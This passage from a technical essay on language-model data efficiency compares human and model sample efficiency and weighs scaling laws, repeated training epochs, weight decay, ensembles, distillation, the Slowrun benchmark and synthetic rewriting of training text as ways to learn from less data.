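Blind people provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that sight accounts for over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet blind and deafblind people reason as well as sighted people, except where a task depends on a missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, and a fluent signer in a signing family may take in as much language as anyone else.

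Deafblind people lose over 99% of sensory data, yet this does not severely damage their reasoning, which suggests that the volume of sensory data does not explain human learning. But they still learn from touch and movement, so their abilities do not prove that words alone would be enough.

Training models on more than text has not closed the gap either. BabyLM has a track for models that learn from captioned images as well as text. No entry in that track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on language tasks, against 55.8 for the better baseline. The organisers suspect that the track's design is partly responsible, so these results are weak evidence.

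Frank's remaining explanation is that children learn through conversation, with adults who simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. In 2025 BabyLM let a larger model teach by giving feedback, but models that simply trained on text generally did better. Presenting material in a planned order, as a school would, has been the most popular idea among entrants but has not produced the winners. A score from a larger model is a poor substitute for a parent's responses, so researchers may not have found the right way to teach a model.

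### What people bring to a new task

Prior knowledge makes people look like faster learners than they are. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a goal. People know before they start that ladders are for climbing, that spikes hurt and that a key probably opens a door. The researchers made versions of the game without these cues by drawing objects as plain blocks, hiding the usable surfaces behind textures, making things that behave alike look different, or turning the game on its side.

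Most of these changes slowed players considerably. When the researchers disguised the main object cues together, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. Removing the meaning of objects barely slowed a reinforcement-learning program playing a smaller related game, because the program had never used that meaning. It did slow down when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.

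So prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster at this game. Its true contribution is larger than this, because even players in the hardest version still expected objects to persist and actions to have consistent effects. The experiment doesn't show how much of this knowledge people inherit and how much they learn as children.

Programs that start with no such knowledge can learn some games about as quickly as people do. Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a program called EfficientZero V2 about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. The program, which learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with those predictions, beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. In Private Eye, where the player has to search for a long time before earning anything, it scored about 100 points against almost 70,000 for the human. Knowing what a clue or a door is for helps most in games like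 this.

Given these results, a large ratio between the data untrained programs need and the data experienced people need is not convincing evidence about learning ability. The results explain much less about a pretrained model, because it already has plenty of prior knowledge.

### Whether predicting text is a fair test

Language models are trained to minimize their loss when predicting the next token of text. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that people's loss on ordinary web text would be far worse than a language model's. Gwern makes the same point about GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that already predicts text better than people do. On this measure people have no sample-efficiency advantage, since a lifetime of reading never gets them to the model's level.

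The objection is correct about loss, but loss is a poor measure of what people are good at. It weights every token equally, so a model can lower its loss by learning how web pages word their copyright notices. People ignore most such regularities. Gwern suggests that people are better at predicting words that matter more, which would help explain how they can reason well despite predicting text badly overall.

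The data gap between people and models therefore depends on what is being learned. People need much less data than models to learn to track objects, follow an argument or pick up a game, but much more to learn the statistics of text. Developers care about loss mainly because models with lower loss have usually been more useful, so the human advantage still matters even though loss does not measure it.

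### A better algorithm or a bigger network

Byrnes thinks the brain has a better learning algorithm. One of his examples is driving, which a teenager can learn in about 30 hours, while Waymo and Tesla have needed enormous amounts of driving data. The usual reply is that the teenager has had some 17 years of experience as well. Byrnes answers that no existing program could use those years. If one could, a company would let it roam virtual worlds, watch videos and read books for the equivalent of 18 years, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He infers that nobody knows how to do this, because it would be far easier than what the car companies do.

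Part of the difference may come from the car's limited memory. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is several thousand times fewer than the connections in a human brain. A network that small may need billions of miles of driving to learn what a larger one could learn from far fewer. But memory limits in the car do not explain why nobody has demonstrated such a general learner in a data centre, which has far more memory.

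Byrnes also argues from biology. People keep learning throughout life and plan with a learned model of the world, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Gwern is sceptical that a much better learning rule exists. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but these at best roughly match backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust each parameter. The human brain also looks like a scaled-up primate brain, with no obvious new mechanism that would account for human intelligence. Both arguments are indirect. The failure of the rules proposed so far is weak evidence against rules that nobody has thought of, and a brain can differ from a language model in ways that do not make it learn faster.

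Gwern conjectures that people learn efficiently because the brain is an extremely large network that makes very large changes as it learns from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and larger networks generally learn more from each token, although current scaling laws limit how much data this can save. In an artificial network, large changes can move the parameters from a solution that mostly memorises the data to one that generalises, which researchers call catapulting. A learner that worked this way would perform badly for most of its training and remember few of its examples. Gwern sees a resemblance to people, who take many years to mature and forget most of their early childhood.

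One could test this idea by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising and lowering the size of each weight update. BabyLM can't settle the question because its models are about a million times smaller than a brain. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely", and it is best treated as a suggestion for an experiment.

### Learning from nothing and learning one more skill

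Most of these objections concern how a learner gets started, and Patel thinks they fail to explain why models still need so much data afterwards. Even after pretraining, a model needs the work of hundreds of experts for each new skill, whereas a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

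Word learning shows a similar difference. Children have heard at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that they learn new words faster and faster. What they already know makes the next word easier to learn. Language models show no such acceleration, though the Princeton models may be an exception, since their vocabularies grew almost exactly as the children's did.

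The gap between people and language models is much smaller when a model learns in context, as GPT-6 Astra did with the games in ARC-AGI-3. Models are therefore sample-inefficient mainly when they learn a new skill by updating their parameters.

The gap between people and models in learning one more skill matters more for the training-data bottleneck than the gap in learning from nothing. Developers already have tens of trillions of tokens of general text, which they can reuse for every new model. A method that taught grammar and common facts from a thousandth of that text would mostly save data they aren't short of. But examples of expert work often don't exist until someone pays for them, and the developer has to pay again for each skill. If a model could learn a skill from one expert's examples, much of this expense would disappear.

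The gap in learning from scratch still matters in practice where little text exists, as is the case for most of the world's languages. Kalamang, for example, has too few speakers to produce a trillion tokens, even if they were paid to do it. A model of Kalamang must either draw on training in languages with more text or learn about as efficiently as a child learning Kalamang.

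## What larger models and repeated reading can save

A developer can get more out of a fixed amount of text without a new learning method, either by training a larger model on it or by training on it several times. Researchers have measured both approaches well enough to estimate how much data they save.

### Larger models learn more from each token

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding vocabulary embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit. Larger models reached any given loss in fewer training steps and on fewer tokens. A model eight times larger needed only about five times as much text to keep a lack of data from raising its loss.

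"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that developers with more computing should use nearly all of the increase to train bigger models. The text required would then grow only as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computing, which would have made data shortages a minor problem. With 100 times as much computing, a developer would need about 3.5 times as much text, compared with 10 times as much under the later Chinchilla rule.

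Their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. When a developer used compute C optimally, loss fell as C^−0.050. The lowest loss any model could reach on D tokens fell as D^−0.095, or only C^−0.026 if D grows as C^0.27. With enough compute, the first formula therefore predicts a loss below the minimum given by the second for the same text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled their training runs. Kaplan's team used a schedule of one fixed length and read off the losses for smaller datasets partway through. A model does worse partway through a long schedule than at the end of a short one, so this made training on moderate amounts of text look less effective than it was. The correction changed how much text a developer should use, but larger models still learn more per token, as the Chinchilla law also implies.

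### What an infinitely large model would save

In the Chinchilla law, the loss above the floor E is the sum of a size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss as a finite model with a larger data term, and therefore with less text. The amount of text saved depends on how large the finite model's size term was.

Suppose a developer has divided a computing budget between model size and text in the best possible way. Training takes computing in proportion to N × D, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. This shrinks the size term by about α% and enlarges the data term by about β%. At the best division, the two changes cancel out:

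αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two terms together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model trained on D∞ tokens reaches the same loss when

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the ratio of the two amounts of text gives

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

E, A and B cancel, so the result depends only on the exponents. With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, 1 + β/α is 1.82, and raising that to the power 1/0.28 gives 8.5. Making the model larger can therefore cut the text needed to, at best, a little under an eighth.

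Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI later reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a chart and showed, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), that the formula fits them poorly with the published constants. The original team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The new fit has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which gives a saving of 7.1. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, and shifting both by that much gives a saving between 6.4 and 8.0. Lovelace and colleagues' fits to three other sets of single-pass runs, with standard training settings, imply savings of 5.9, 7.2 and 7.9.

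The table shows how much training data a developer would save by making a compute-optimal model larger by different finite amounts while keeping the loss the same.

| Increase in model size | Text saved, published exponents | Text saved, Epoch AI's exponents | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.7 to 2.9 times |
| 20 times | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
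| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold | 17 to 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 137 to 160 times |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold | infinite |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the brain's larger size, a common explanation, cannot account for how much less data people need than models. The brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a frontier model has parameters. But he says even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the data, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient. He concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

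The tenfold figure is slightly too high, but the difference hardly affects his argument. A model 20 times larger would cut the data needed only a little over fourfold. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 165,000 times as many tokens as Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. An 8.5-fold saving would still leave a ratio of about 19,000.

Patel also says that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and the formula supports this. For a given α, the saving is less than e^(1/α), whatever the value of β. At α = 0.34 that limit is 19. A thousandfold saving would require an α below 0.145, less than half the value in any of these fits.

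### Why small models trained on a lot of text could save more

The saving of 7 to 8.5 applies to compute-optimal models. Developers often train small models, which are cheap to run, on far more text. In those models, the size term makes up most of the loss above the floor, so removing it saves much more text.

For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens takes as much compute to train as Chinchilla. By Epoch AI's constants, its size term adds 0.18 to the loss and its data term adds 0.03. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss on 80 billion tokens, a saving of about 170-fold. The Chinchilla paper's original constants give a saving of about 60-fold.

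Most of this saving doesn't require an enormous model. By Epoch AI's constants, a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters could reach the same loss on about 570 billion tokens, 24 times less text, with less than a fifth of the training computation. The developer of the small model in effect used extra text to reduce running costs. If text became scarce, the developer could train a larger model on less text, but each request would cost more to answer.

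### Training on the same text again

Size saves text by getting more from a single pass. The other simple method is to train for several epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They expressed the value of repeated text as the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

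D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, a fitted constant of about 15, controls how quickly repeats lose their value.

Suppose a developer trains on 100 billion unique tokens for four epochs, so R is 3. Then e^(−3/15) is 0.819, and R* × (1 − 0.819) is about 2.7. Adding the first pass gives 3.7, so the four epochs together are worth about 370 billion fresh tokens, and the three extra passes are nearly as good as new text. Sixteen epochs are worth only 10.5 times the unique text, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times.

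The experiments match the formula for small numbers of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced up to half of the text with Python code and found no decline in performance on language tasks. They suggest that a developer could combine the two methods by doubling the data with code and then training on it for four epochs.

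A single pass leaves a lot unlearned when text is very scarce. With 100 million tokens, the best results came from 20 to 60 times more parameters and epochs than the compute-optimal single-pass model used. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times more computation.

### When more passes do harm

In this formula, repeating text can stop lowering the loss but can't raise it. In practice, with enough repetition, loss on new text rises even as loss on the training text keeps falling, as happened in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' 44-epoch runs. This happens because the model overfits, meaning it learns details of its training text, such as the exact wording of one page, that don't help it predict other text.

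Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

In this formula, P is a fitted constant. Each repeat counts as fresh text in the data term but also adds to a penalty that grows with the number of parameters per unique token. Across models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

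In the most detailed version of the law, the penalty also grows faster than the number of repeats. The table applies that version to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. It leaves out the size term and the floor because they are the same in every row.

| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
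| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

This model performs about its best after eight epochs, and worse after sixteen than after four. More carefully chosen text hardly changes this. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated the study on web pages selected for educational value, P fell by only 5%.

The usual remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A pattern that recurs throughout the text keeps pushing the relevant parameters back up, but a detail that appears on only one page does so too rarely to last. Raising the strength of weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but models with strong weight decay do worse when they read each token only once. A strength of 3.0 nearly eliminated the penalty but raised the fitted floor of the loss from 1.84 to 2.79.

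Strong weight decay is therefore worth using when a developer has much more computing than text. According to the law, the best model for 500 million unique tokens and a large computing budget had 5 billion parameters and was trained for two epochs under standard weight decay, but had 2.5 billion parameters and was trained for four epochs under strong weight decay. The researchers trained both models, and the loss was 2.90 with standard weight decay and 2.81 with strong weight decay.

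Muennighoff and colleagues advised spending extra computing on smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues advise larger models and fewer epochs. The earlier team had used Chinchilla constants fitted to someone else's runs, which described the team's own single-pass results poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those results, the older formula also recommended larger models. They then tested the advice directly with 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached a loss of 2.88, while the smaller model that the older formula had originally recommended reached 2.96 after seven epochs.

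### Tuning and masked inputs

Lovelace and colleagues left most training settings unchanged from run to run. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead searched for the best number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each combination of model size and dataset. Their datasets had between 100 and 400 million tokens, and their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. On 100 million tokens, this model had a loss of 5.30 after one epoch, and 3.34 with 16 epochs and 32 times the standard weight decay. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, the model was nearly 300 times too large for its dataset, yet it did better than the smaller models tuned just as carefully.

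They also found a pattern that the Chinchilla law cannot describe. Because the law adds the size and data terms separately, it predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their runs, larger models gained more. This makes sense, since a model that is too small to store what is in 100 million tokens has little use for another 300 million. They proposed a law called SoftQ, which combines the terms before applying an exponent:

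L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from model size to data. When the researchers fitted each law to the smaller datasets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 and the Chinchilla law's was 0.031.

SoftQ also gives a limit on the loss of an infinitely large model that rereads its text under these tuned settings. On 100 million tokens, that limit is 3.30. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had already reached 3.34, so making it larger could save almost no additional data.

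Xu and colleagues then tested another way to reduce overfitting. In each training step, the model predicts the next tokens of a passage as usual, then again with up to half of the passage blanked out at random. The blanks make it harder for the model to rely on memorised wording. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much at 100 million.

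These multiples depend on the scaling law used to estimate how much more text the ordinary method would have needed. At 300 million tokens, estimates of the value of masking range from 1.17 to 1.55 times. The gains also varied across tasks. The largest was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model without masking did worse than chance, and the improvement is weak evidence of better reading.

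### Whether these laws set a limit

Patel treats the Chinchilla law as a limit on what increasing model size can achieve. The original team fitted the law to models with at most 16 billion parameters that read each token once, so applying it to an infinitely large model is an extreme extrapolation. The law's additive form is also probably wrong in detail. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked size and data. On a large set of training runs called Farseer, the combined formula cut the prediction error for larger models by about two-thirds, although it hardly helped with the runs furthest outside the fitted range.

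Under three differently shaped scaling laws, the saving is around tenfold or less, far short of a thousandfold, though another form could in principle allow much more. To match the Chinchilla model's loss, an infinitely large model would need 4 to 7 times less text under the additive law, depending on whose constants one uses, about 13 times less under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, and about 5 times less under SoftQ. SoftQ's figure deserves little trust by itself, because Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are 3,500 times the size of the largest dataset used to fit it.

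Combining larger models with repeated reading could save more data than either one alone. In ordinary training, the combined saving would be smaller than the 110- to 140-fold gain from multiplying the two savings (16-fold from repetition and 7- to 8.5-fold from size), because larger models overfit faster. In Lovelace and colleagues' law, the penalty for even one repeat grows without limit as the model grows. Xu and colleagues showed that careful tuning avoids the worst of this overfitting, but they still found that the benefit of extra size soon ran out.

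These laws don't limit how efficiently another method could learn, because their constants depend on the training method as well as the text. Strong weight decay alone raised Lovelace and colleagues' estimate of β from 0.43 to 0.53. A new algorithm could have quite different constants or follow a law with a different shape. Even some known techniques, such as averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, fall outside the calculation. Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't mean that machines must stay on their current one.

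The laws also predict loss, which is an imperfect guide to ability, as Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge. In one pair of models in Lovelace and colleagues' results, the one with strong weight decay had a slightly higher loss on web text but was better at predicting the correct answers on 19 question sets. Large differences in loss are a better guide.

By Epoch AI's constants, an infinitely large model that read 200 million tokens once, about as much text as a person reads, would have a loss of about 3.7, while Chinchilla's is about 2.0. Even if rereading had its full 16-fold value, the loss would be about 2.5. So a standard model limited to that much text cannot predict text as well as Chinchilla, however large it is and however often it rereads. People can't predict text that well either, yet they reason well. The laws therefore don't rule out a model that learns to reason from 200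 million tokens while remaining poor at predicting text.

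## Training methods that spend more computing on each document

A developer with spare computing power can also have models do more work on each page, as Aschenbrenner's student did. It can train many models on the same text and combine them, have a model write about the text, or turn each page into many different exercises. Nearly all of these methods use more computing to learn from less data, so a claimed reduction in data means little unless the extra computing is reported too.

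### Unlimited computing on 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. They first tuned the model size and number of epochs in standard training, and the best loss they reached was 3.75. Training for more epochs than that made the models overfit, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

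Next they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, separately for each size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, over 30 times the usual 0.1. With these settings larger models did better again, up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times the size that the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule recommends for so little text. The losses fitted a simple formula, with N in billions of parameters:

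L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The size term roughly halves each time the model doubles in size, and at 1.4 billion parameters it is only about 0.04. A single model trained this way could therefore never get its loss much below 3.43, however large it was.

To get below that limit, the researchers separately trained a group of models, called an ensemble, and averaged their predictions. The members had the same size, settings and training text, but started from different random parameters and read the text in a different order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The remaining excess loss shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of members, so five members give about 80% of the benefit of infinitely many.

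The best settings for a single model were not the best for members of a large ensemble. The ensemble did better when each member made about twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay, even though each member then overfit more. Kim and colleagues also estimated what would happen if both the number of members and the size of each member grew without limit.

| Method | Multiple reached by models they trained | Estimated multiple with unlimited computing | Estimated lowest loss |
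|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, tuned size and epochs | 1 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one large model | 2.09 | 2.29 | 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble of large models | 3.75 | 5.17 | 3.17 |

The best-known figure, 5.17 times less data, comes from two rounds of extrapolation. The researchers fitted curves to find the limit for each model size, then fitted another curve to those limits. The figure of 3.75 times comes from an ensemble they actually trained, made up of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

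Training that ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, if each member made 16 passes through the text, as the team's rule for ensembles implies. Training a model of the size recommended by the 20-token rule, with one pass through the same text, would take 1.2 × 10^16 operations, about 11,000 times fewer. Computing for the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate an 11,000-fold increase takes nearly six years.

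### Why averaging separately trained models helps

Part of the benefit comes from the averaging itself. Suppose the right next word is "river", and two models each give it a probability of 0.5. The first gives 0.4 to "road" and 0.1 to "wall", while the second gives 0.1 to "road" and 0.4 to "wall". Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to taking geometric means, and this gives 0.5 for "river" and 0.2 for each wrong word. Dividing these by their sum, 0.9, makes them add up to 1 and raises "river" to 0.56. The loss on this word falls from 0.69 to 0.59, although neither model predicted it better than the other.

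In general, the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members plus ln Z, where Z is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each possible next token, summed over all tokens. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means sum to 1, so Z is at most 1 and ln Z is never positive. The ensemble therefore never does worse than its members do on average, and it gains most when they disagree about the wrong answers. This suggests why overfitted members can make a good ensemble. Each has memorised chance details of its training text in its own way, and averaging removes much of what they do not share.

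Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) to explain why several small models can beat one large model. Text often contains several clues to the same answer. For instance, a verb and an article several words earlier may both show that a subject is plural. A single model tends to learn whichever clue it finds first, and once that clue predicts well, further training does little to teach it the other. Models that start from different random parameters learn different clues, and the ensemble can use them all. Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for simplified data, so it is a plausible but not established explanation of what happens in language models.

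### Putting an ensemble back into one model

Running an ensemble takes as much computing as running all its members. The usual remedy is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text without a prompt, mixed this text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on the mixture.

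The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the student had 3.36, and the best ordinary model of the student's size had 3.57. The student was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of its improvement over the ordinary model. Its loss was also below the estimated limit for an infinitely large single model trained directly. So the extra computing is needed mainly during training, and running the finished model doesn't require it.

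Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher improved a new model of the same size in this way, bringing it to about 3.43. This seems odd, because the student was also trained on all of the teacher's data. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that the student, which starts from its own random parameters, ends up combining the teacher's clues with its own. They stress that the student must also be trained on the original text, since other researchers have found that models trained only on generated text can get worse.

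### What happened on mathematical text

Kim and colleagues report a larger multiple in the same paper. They further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion parameters, on four billion tokens of mathematical web text. They compared it with the same model trained on the full 73 billion tokens using the training recipe that came with the dataset, and averaged the scores over three sets of mathematics questions.

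| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original recipe | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original recipe | 39.2% |

The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the new method. About half of the ten-point gain over the original recipe on four billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes, and the run on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches. With better settings, that run might well have scored higher, which would reduce the multiple.

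The experiment is still the most relevant one for developers, because it involves teaching one more subject to a model already trained on a great deal of text. Strong weight decay, which mattered so much in training from scratch, did not help here, so the remedy depends on the situation.

### The Slowrun benchmark

Q Labs, a small research company, runs an open competition called *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The name plays on "speedruns", contests to train a small model as fast as possible. Some tracks limit training to minutes or hours, but the unlimited track allows up to 64 high-end H100 chips for a week.

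The amount of text is close to what the main BabyLM track allows, but models can train on it any number of times. Results improved quickly, and the amount of computing used also grew quickly. The table lists some of the records on the unlimited track. The multiples come from a reference curve that Q Labs published later. It shows how well nanochat, a simple open program for training small models, does with different amounts of text.

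| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Chip-hours | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model, strong weight decay | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Average of eight models | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models, better architecture | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

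In eight weeks the multiple roughly tripled and the computing grew about 350-fold. Some of the progress came from better design. On the track with a one-hour limit, better architectures and settings lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 between February and late April. The unlimited track had needed an ensemble to reach that loss at the beginning of March. The highest multiples, however, required a great deal of additional computing.

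Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a cheaper way to build an ensemble. Training every member from scratch wastes computing, because each one has to learn the basics again. Their method instead collects many members from a few long training runs:

1. Training proceeds in cycles of two epochs. At the start of each cycle the program raises the learning rate, which pushes the model away from its present solution, and then lowers it so that the model settles into a new one. The program saves a copy, called a snapshot, at the end.
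2. After the first few cycles, the model learns to match the previous snapshot's probabilities as well as the actual next token. The text shows only that "sofa" came next. The snapshot may also show that "couch" would have been nearly as likely, which is more to learn from.
3. When training ends, the program uses a small sample of unseen text to choose how much weight each snapshot gets in the average.

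The main result used a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained in two runs of 64 cycles each, for a total of 128 snapshots and 256 epochs. It reached a loss of 3.003, a multiple of about 12, while eight separately trained models given the same 256 epochs reached 3.048, a multiple of 10. Without the matching of earlier snapshots, the loss was 3.028. When the weighting was limited to eight snapshots, only two of those selected were among the eight best individually, because the others corrected errors that the best ones shared.

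Mandal and colleagues then nearly quadrupled the training budget, to 960 epochs. This lowered the loss to 2.987 but raised the multiple by less than 10%, to 12.9, the highest for Slowrun text as of June 2026.

### What a multiple of 12.9 is a multiple of

The multiples of 12.9 for q0 and 5.17 for the method of Kim and colleagues are measured against different baselines, so they don't show that q0 is more than twice as good. Kim's team compared its ensembles with standard training whose model size and number of epochs it had tuned. q0 is compared with the nanochat curve, which its control runs show is a weaker baseline. After one ordinary epoch, Q Labs' model had a loss of 3.802, which is already a multiple of 2.3 on that curve. After four ordinary epochs, the loss was 3.365, a multiple of 4.0. A better model and a few extra passes achieve that much without an ensemble, and q0's gain over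 the four-epoch run is about threefold.

Performance on questions improved as well. Mandal and colleagues estimated the multiple at 16 from average accuracy on three simple tests of science and everyday knowledge, but this figure is less reliable than the one based on loss. The scaled-up q0 scored 66.0% and the ordinary ensemble 64.4%, while the standard error on each test was about one percentage point. The reference curve is also so flat that a model trained on 1.2 billion tokens scored slightly lower than one trained on a billion, so a tiny difference in accuracy can change the estimate by hundreds of millions of tokens.

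These models are also still very weak. The best one predicts text about as well as a small nanochat model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, and correctly answers about half of ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions. Nobody has yet shown that q0 gives a model trained on 100 million tokens the abilities that BabyLM models lack, such as learning a new task from its prompt.

In the most recent work from Q Labs, *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to molecules, DNA and crystal structures, using one recipe for repeated data. It matched each field's baseline trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These multiples can't be compared with the ones for text, because the baselines differ, but they make it unlikely that the gains are specific to web pages.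 The gains also matter in themselves, because making and testing a new molecule costs much more than collecting a new web page.

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to work on training models with less data and less computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It has no product, and the funding is not evidence of a technical result. Its aim is more ambitious than anything Slowrun has achieved, because Slowrun's largest data savings required far more computing.

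### Rewriting the text

Another way to spend computing on a document is to have a model write more text about it. This helps because models are poor at learning a fact from a single wording. In a controlled experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, then on how to answer questions. A model that had seen only one version of each biography answered about 10% of questions about the people correctly. Accuracy rose to about 97% when each biography appeared in five versions that gave the same facts with the sentences in different orders.

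EntiGraph, introduced by Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), applies this lesson to small collections of documents. It prompts a language model to list the people, places and ideas in a document, then to write about how pairs and triples of them are related according to the document. A document that mentions 50 such entities has 1,225 pairs, so even a short one can yield a lot of new text, with each passage presenting the same facts in a different way.

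Yang and Band's team used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens, then trained Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, on the result. The smaller model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could search the texts while answering, so training captured about 80% of the benefit of search. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less, and further training on the original texts did not help.

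GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the model being trained, so it might have added knowledge that was not in the documents. But GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions without access to the documents, so the smaller model must have learned something from the documents themselves. It still benefited from the stronger model's ability to read well and explain clearly. This help is useful when a company wants a small model to learn its manuals, but a developer training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to use.

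Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining generates new training text without a stronger teacher model. In the 2025 paper of that name, Zitong Yang, Aonan Zhang and colleagues searched the training set for pairs of related documents, such as two reviews of the same café or a paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. That model then wrote new documents based on the rest of the training set, and the researchers trained a new model on the real and generated text together. The generated documents went beyond paraphrase, usually keeping the central idea of the original and developing it differently.

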